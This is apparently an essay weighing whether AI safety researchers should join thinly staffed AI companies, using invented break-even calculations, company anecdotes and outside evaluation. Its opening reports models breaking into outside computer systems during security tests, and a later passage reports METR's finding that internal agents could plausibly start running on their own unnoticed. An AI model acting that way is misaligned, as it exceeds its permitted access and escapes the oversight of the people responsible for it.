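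Anthropic's models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed weak operational security and two alignment problems in the models. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI both then reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, to improve safety. Slowing down is a real sacrifice for a company in a race. Both companies acted only after the incidents, though, and it would be more impressive if their safety staff had persuaded them to slow down beforehand.

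Supportive leaders and a big team together seem to produce decisions that neither produces alone. Anthropic can find a problem, have a second team check it and then give up some speed or revenue to fix it. Going by METR's reviews, that isn't enough to show that the resulting models are safe, so a newcomer would still have useful work to do.

### What can a candidate settle before joining?

Some work, such as running standard tests, needs very little support from leaders. But delaying a release or giving up computing power needs the agreement of someone who can order it. Nothing in OpenAI's history suggests that extra colleagues or a senior title can replace that agreement for long.

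A candidate can't negotiate a chief executive's beliefs. Promises about them are weak evidence too, since Kim asked about safety before he joined xAI and liked the answers. Requests that require the company to give something up now are more useful. A candidate has the most bargaining power between getting an offer and signing it, and a company that refuses a small request at that point probably won't grant a large one later.

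A researcher's best-supported request is for a second safety post, with a budget and a date by which the company will fill it. Asch's experiments suggest that gaining a first ally matters more than gaining any later one. Two friends who apply together might get the second post more easily than one person who asks for a colleague.

Rank is partly negotiable. Few companies will make a new researcher an executive, but some might let the researcher report to an executive who isn't responsible for the launch schedule, or send test results to the board without a manager's approval. The bank studies give some support to both arrangements. The researcher should also ask what happens if that executive leaves, since Murati's departure ended whatever protection she gave OpenAI's researchers.

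Any promise of computing power should be in writing. As OpenAI's pledge shows, it should state which team gets the computing power, from what date, and whether the amount grows as the company buys more chips. If the company's computing power grew more than tenfold after the candidate joined, 2% of each month's total would be more than 20% of the total on the day they joined.

Korbak's dismissal suggests that anyone whose job includes talking to outside evaluators should also ask for a written list of whom they may talk to, what they may share and who can approve an exception. An honest company could easily provide one. The list wouldn't stop a company from firing them for another reason, but it would make it harder to claim that the conversations themselves broke the rules.

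## Which candidates should choose the thinly staffed company?

A thinly staffed company is a good choice for an engineer skilled at getting safeguards adopted and for a leader who gets a real budget. It is usually a poor choice for a researcher whose work other companies can use. It suits a new graduate only if someone there can teach them. These answers come from one comparison, and most of the numbers in it are guesses.

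### The break-even chance

Let *p* be the chance that the company lets the candidate's work take effect, *B* the value of the work if it does, and *c* the downsides of taking the job. The thinly staffed company is the better choice if *p* × *B* − *c* is greater than the value of the candidate's best alternative.

In the invented example of two applicants for one place, joining the crowded team added 58 units, after allowing for what the runner-up would do instead. The same example put the candidate's work at xAI at 80 units. Suppose that work removes five times as much risk at xAI as it would elsewhere, because xAI has so little protection already. *B* is then 400. If the costs are 10, the candidate should choose xAI when

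*p* × 400 − 10 > 58

which means that *p* must exceed 68/400, or 17%. The job can therefore be worth taking even if the work will probably come to nothing.

The break-even chance depends heavily on *B*. If *B* is 200, *p* must exceed 34%, and if *B* is 800, 8.5% is enough. *B* should leave out anything that xAI's next applicant would have done. In the earlier example, a less worried engineer would have produced 30 of the 80 units, which leaves 50. *B* is then five times 50, or 250, and the break-even chance rises to 27%.

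The value of the alternative, joining the well-staffed company, matters just as much. It was only 8 units when the runner-up was nearly as good and had nothing else useful to do, but 100 when the team had room for both applicants.

| Value if the work takes effect (*B*) | Alternative worth 8 | Alternative worth 58 | Alternative worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 34% | 55% |
| 400 | 4.5% | 17% | 27.5% |
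| 800 | 2% | 8.5% | 14% |

Usually only part of a researcher's work takes effect, so it helps to estimate *p* for each task. Suppose 100 of the 400 units come from running standard safety tests and 300 from delaying a dangerous release. A candidate with a 60% chance of doing the first and a 5% chance of doing the second can expect 60 + 15 = 75 units, slightly more than the 68 needed. Someone who wants the job only for the chance to delay a release should expect just the 15 units.

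The candidate can also leave. Suppose both jobs last three years, and after one year at xAI it is clear whether the work will have an effect. A candidate who then quits a hopeless job and spends the other two years on the alternative still gets two-thirds of the 58 units. This lowers the break-even chance from 17% to about 8%, assuming the alternative is still available a year later and the candidate will admit the job is hopeless.

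### Why nobody has a good estimate of *p*

Too few people have done these jobs for a candidate to estimate the odds of success from their results. Suppose a candidate learns that three people have held a similar post at xAI and that one of them got an important safeguard adopted. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 91%. Even that wide range assumes that the three were like the candidate and that the company hasn't changed, but Jimmy Ba, who according to Kim blocked safety work at xAI, left in February 2026.

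The evidence that does exist is often ambiguous. In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft of its risk framework and said it planned to release an updated version within three months, but it took six. Perhaps the leaders didn't care about the delay, in which case *p* is low, or perhaps two or three people had too much to do and one more would have made a real difference.

*p* also differs between companies. Meta took part in an outside assessment of its internal models in early 2026, and its safety grade rose that summer while xAI's fell. A safety hire's work therefore seems more likely to take effect at Meta than at xAI. But Meta has been hiring experienced people, so one more hire probably adds less there, and it isn't obvious which company is the better choice.

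A candidate only needs to judge whether *p* is above or below the break-even point. In the example where that point is 17%, someone who thinks *p* is between 20% and 50% can accept the offer without a more precise estimate. If they think *p* could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, they need to learn more, and the easiest way is to ask for a small concession before signing.

### Personal costs

The biggest drawback for most junior people is slower learning. If a graduate spends two years without a good mentor and then produces 3 units a year less for the next ten years, the total loss is 30 units, three times the figure of 10 used above. An experienced engineer may lose almost nothing this way, and could learn faster than before by having to do everything.

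Isolation is unpleasant and makes mistakes harder to catch. A lone safety hire has nobody to tell them that a worrying result is only a bug, or that they have begun to accept things that would have shocked them a year earlier. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, describes such a lapse, saying he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to go on with work he loved. He had plenty of colleagues, so having them isn't enough, but a candidate can at least arrange to talk regularly with outsiders who disagree with their employer.

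Early dismissal is also a drawback, but a candidate who has already reduced *B* because the job may last only a year shouldn't subtract the lost two years again under *c*. Money is a separate matter. Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, planned to keep his finances comfortable enough to cope with leaving or with Anthropic's shares losing their value. Such a plan is even more useful at a company where safety staff have tended not to last. A person who can't afford to lose their unvested shares may stay quiet to keep them.

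Harm to reputation is harder to predict. Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026, and Virginia's attorney general alleged that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Anyone whose CV lists safety work on Grok may have to explain what they were doing at the time. Their answer might even help them if they can point to a safeguard they built or a warning they gave in writing.

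### What a person can learn and say later

People who leave AI companies take useful knowledge with them. 80,000 Hours' career advice for staff at these companies, *What should you do next?*, gives two examples from OpenAI. Jade Leung, who led its governance work, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Kim, who became president of the Center for AI Safety within nine months of his dismissal, could tell New York's city council what he had seen inside xAI.

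These are success stories, and 80,000 Hours chose its examples to encourage people. Kim's new employer also had other reasons to want him. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) stresses the training tools and research systems he built for Grok, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the charity, already knew him from xAI. A less senior person who leaves after a year having accomplished little can't count on another employer wanting them as much.

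Former staff of well-staffed companies get attention too. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, important staff who still worked there publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A lone safety hire at xAI would have no such colleagues to back them up. But they might know more, because large companies can restrict their most sensitive results to senior staff, while the only person who tests a model for dangerous abilities necessarily sees the results.

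A person can usually blow the whistle only once, because the company may then keep them away from sensitive work, even if the law stops it from firing them. It is also hard to know when to speak, since danger tends to build gradually. Evidence that seems damning to a specialist may mean little to a journalist. The chance to speak out is a benefit of the job, but probably not a good enough reason to take it.

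### Could the hire do harm?

A safety researcher who joins a careless company risks more than wasted time, because the hire can make the company look more careful than it is. Customers, regulators and future employees may trust it more because a respected researcher works there, even if managers ignore everything the researcher recommends.

If that false reassurance does 50 units of harm whenever the work fails, the candidate needs *p* × 400 − (1 − *p*) × 50 − 10 to exceed 58, which raises the break-even chance of success from 17% to 26%. The harm could be much larger for a well-known researcher, whose name impresses more people.

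Rankin reported that SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, answered the lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon by saying it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" misused Grok. Companies will say things like this whether or not they have good safety staff. An honest employee may make such a statement truer by building the protections, or may only make it more convincing. A candidate can reduce that risk by refusing to appear in publicity and by writing down, before starting, what they do and don't endorse.

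Carlsmith did this when he joined Anthropic. He published a long account of his disagreements with the company, in which he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at more than 10%. He shared the post with Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A candidate could ask xAI or Meta for the same terms. If the company refused, that would suggest it values the candidate's reputation more than their opinions.

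Safety work can also help the company compete. A filter that stops jailbreaks makes Grok easier to sell to banks, and a finished safety report removes a legal obstacle to releasing the next model. This competitive help is worst when the work makes a dangerous product acceptable without making it much safer, and it matters less if the company would have released the model anyway.

The risk is greater for someone who takes an ordinary engineering job and hopes to move into safety later. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2023) says that the vast majority of jobs at the leading companies probably speed up AI progress, including many outside research and engineering, though some safety jobs are exceptions. Kim spent most of his time at xAI on engineering other than safety work. That gave him the standing to raise safety concerns, but it also helped improve Grok.

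### Is it wrong to join any of these companies?

Some people think a candidate should turn down both offers. They argue that most safety work at the leading companies lets those companies keep building more powerful systems without solving the hardest problems, and that nobody who joins now will gain enough influence to change their course. Bengio made a similar appeal to current staff in October 2026. He granted that they have far more information and resources than the public, but said that safety work at the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes came second to shipping the next model.

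Bengio would like some of these people to join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, so he isn't a neutral adviser. But his advice is practical. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, so people who leave a company have another place to work.

Carlsmith replies that a job can do good even at a company that does harm overall. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't think that question settles whether to work there. He knows several safety-minded people at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he believes they are right to work there. If he is right, xAI's faults don't by themselves rule out a safety job there.

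The general objection may not affect the choice between the two companies. Suppose joining either one does 30 units of harm by helping it race. Anthropic's 58 units fall to 28. At a *p* of 17%, xAI's 68 units also fall to 28, after subtracting 10 for costs and 30 for the harm. The break-even chance is still 17%. But a nonprofit job worth 45 units, which used to be worse than either offer, is now better than both.

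The objection does affect the choice if the harm differs between companies. Helping Anthropic might do more harm because it is closer to the frontier, so its progress pushes everyone else to go faster. Helping a careless follower might do more harm because it could shrink the lead that safety-minded companies have. Alexander (2026) relies on that lead in *Against SURA*, where he argues against the view that safety-minded staff should quit. He would prefer a worldwide pause. If governments don't agree to one, his backup plan is for the safety-minded companies in the lead to stop together just before they reach superintelligence and do alignment research for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows. The plan needs those companies to have the best possible alignment teams.

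On this view, a talented alignment researcher should usually join the careful leader. A hire who makes a careless rival more competitive shortens the lead the plan depends on. If the leaders are 26 weeks ahead and the hire's work speeds the rival up by one week, their lead falls to 25 weeks. The plan also requires the leaders to stop when they need to, and Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that were the right thing to do.

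Carlsmith also takes seriously the worry that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the field's talent. This concentration could lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the field too exposed if Anthropic goes wrong. He joined anyway because his work on Claude's principles suited him and was best done there. That reason doesn't apply to someone whose skills would be equally useful at several companies.

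80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* calls these jobs an important option with good career prospects, a risk of doing substantial harm, and an impact that is hard to assess. Events in the year before its 2024 revision had made the charity more worried about such jobs, but it still thought some people should take them, depending on the role, the company and the person (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024).

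### Four candidates

The numbers for these four people are invented, like those above, and the last column gives the chance of success that each would need.

| Candidate | Alternative | *B* | *c* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New graduate, no mentor at the company | 8 | 100 | 30 | 38% |
| Experienced researcher with exportable research | 58 | 80 | 10 | 85% |
| Senior engineer who gets things adopted | 100 | 400 | 10 | 28% |
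| Leader with a team of ten | 100 | 2,000 | 630 | 37% |

**The new graduate** is the easiest of the four for Anthropic to replace, which is a reason to send them to xAI, but they would also achieve the least there. They don't yet know which tests to run or how to persuade a product manager, and nobody on a team of three has much time to teach them. A 38% chance of success seems far too high for them.

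Good supervision could reverse this. Meta has hired three leading researchers in AI security, and if one of them agreed to supervise the graduate, *c* might fall to 10 and *p* might be 25%. The job would then be worth 15 units, compared with 8 for taking a place at Anthropic that someone else would have filled nearly as well. Before accepting, the graduate should agree on a named supervisor and regular meetings. Without these, a training programme or a nonprofit with a good mentor is probably better than xAI, and may well be better than Anthropic too.

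**The experienced researcher** gets no fivefold advantage from xAI's lack of protection, because other companies can use the research wherever it comes from. Their work at xAI is worth at most the original 80 units. To choose xAI, they would have to be 85% sure that it would give them enough computing power and let them publish. If Anthropic would have hired both them and the runner-up, the Anthropic job is worth 100 units, and xAI would be the worse choice even if they were certain of both conditions.

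The exception is a researcher who has finished a method and now wants companies to use it. Adding the method to Grok is in-house work, so the researcher's situation becomes more like the engineer's. They might do this in six months, or as a consultant, and then go back to research.

**The senior engineer** has the strongest case for choosing xAI. They can build a filter without much help, and they know how to persuade the head of product to leave it on. Such people are scarce everywhere, including at Google DeepMind, so their alternative is worth 100 units in the table. Even so, they need only a 28% chance of success at xAI for it to be the better choice.

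A candidate's past is better evidence about *p* than anything they could learn about xAI. An engineer who has twice persuaded an unwilling company to adopt a safeguard has some reason to think they could do it again. Having been popular at a company that already agreed with them doesn't show that they can persuade an unwilling one. Candidates who are unsure can start with tasks that need little support, such as running tests that others designed, and try harder ones once colleagues trust them.

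**The leader** seems to have an even better case if the recruits wouldn't otherwise be doing safety work. A team of ten could do work worth 2,000 units, so if the leader's own losses are 50, the offer needs only a 7.5% chance of success. If each recruit leaves safety work worth 58 units, the total loss rises by 580 and the break-even chance rises to 37%. The leader should therefore recruit mainly from outside AI safety, for example security engineers from banks or people who built fraud filters. They give up less safety work to join, and many of a thinly staffed company's most urgent jobs don't need an alignment specialist.

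Someone with a team, a budget and access to the chief executive may well have a better than 37% chance of getting safety work adopted, provided the company delivers what it offered. Access alone didn't protect Kim, and OpenAI's Superalignment team didn't receive the budget it was promised. A leader should be able to fill posts without seeking approval each time, and should know who can take the budget away. A leader who gets only the title is in the same position as the engineer but is more visible to the public, which makes the false reassurance worse.

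### Joining as a group

Several people could apply together to avoid working alone. Suppose each of three friends would have only a 10% chance of success at xAI on their own. Each could expect 40 − 10 = 30 units, well short of the 58 from their alternative, so all three should turn it down. If they went as a group, their work would have to make up for 174 units of forgone alternatives and 30 units of downsides. If success together would be worth 1,000 units, somewhat less than three times 400 because of diminishing returns, they would need at least about a 20% chance of it, about double the chance each has alone.

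Candidates might do better at a thinly staffed company if three of them joined together. They could check one another's work, share the night shifts and back each other up in meetings, as the allies did in Asch's experiments. Three people would also have roughly doubled xAI's safety staff of two to four in 2025. But a manager who wanted to get rid of one might dismiss them all, and a group that arrives with an agreed plan may look like a faction. They should be open with the company about wanting to work together, since it would probably find out anyway.

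There is very little evidence on whether this works. The closest case is Meta's hiring of the Virtue AI founders. They had a business that Meta wanted, which gave them more bargaining power than three job applicants would have. Nothing public shows yet whether they have changed Meta's decisions. No AI company seems to have hired a group of safety researchers who organised themselves to strengthen a weak team.

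### Helping from outside

A candidate who turns down the thinly staffed company can still help it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join the testing organisation METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that political support for slowing down is unlikely while nobody outside can see what the companies are doing. An evaluator can also work on several companies at once. If a new test adds 20 units of safety at each of four companies, it adds 80 in total, more than the 58 from the crowded team.

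Companies sometimes let outside researchers examine their AI systems. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that its staff got access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without anyone's knowledge. Meta got this expert scrutiny without having to hire anyone.

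xAI wasn't among the four. It may have refused, or METR may not have asked. Either way, outside evaluation reached one company with a recent history of thin staffing and missed the other, which probably needed it more.

Outside advice has a longer record at xAI. Hendrycks became its safety adviser in 2023 for a symbolic salary of $1 and no shares, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). He could speak to the company's leaders and had no money to lose by being frank. But xAI released Grok 4 without publishing safety tests while he was advising it, as Fortune reported, and he couldn't stop Ba from firing Kim. Nobody outside the company knows what xAI would have done without him.

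Outside evaluators depend on someone inside the company to answer their emails, give them the right version of the model and make sure managers read the results. That person doesn't need to be a brilliant researcher. A safety hire at xAI who got the company into METR's next assessment would bring in a team of experienced evaluators, which METR can't arrange without the company's consent.
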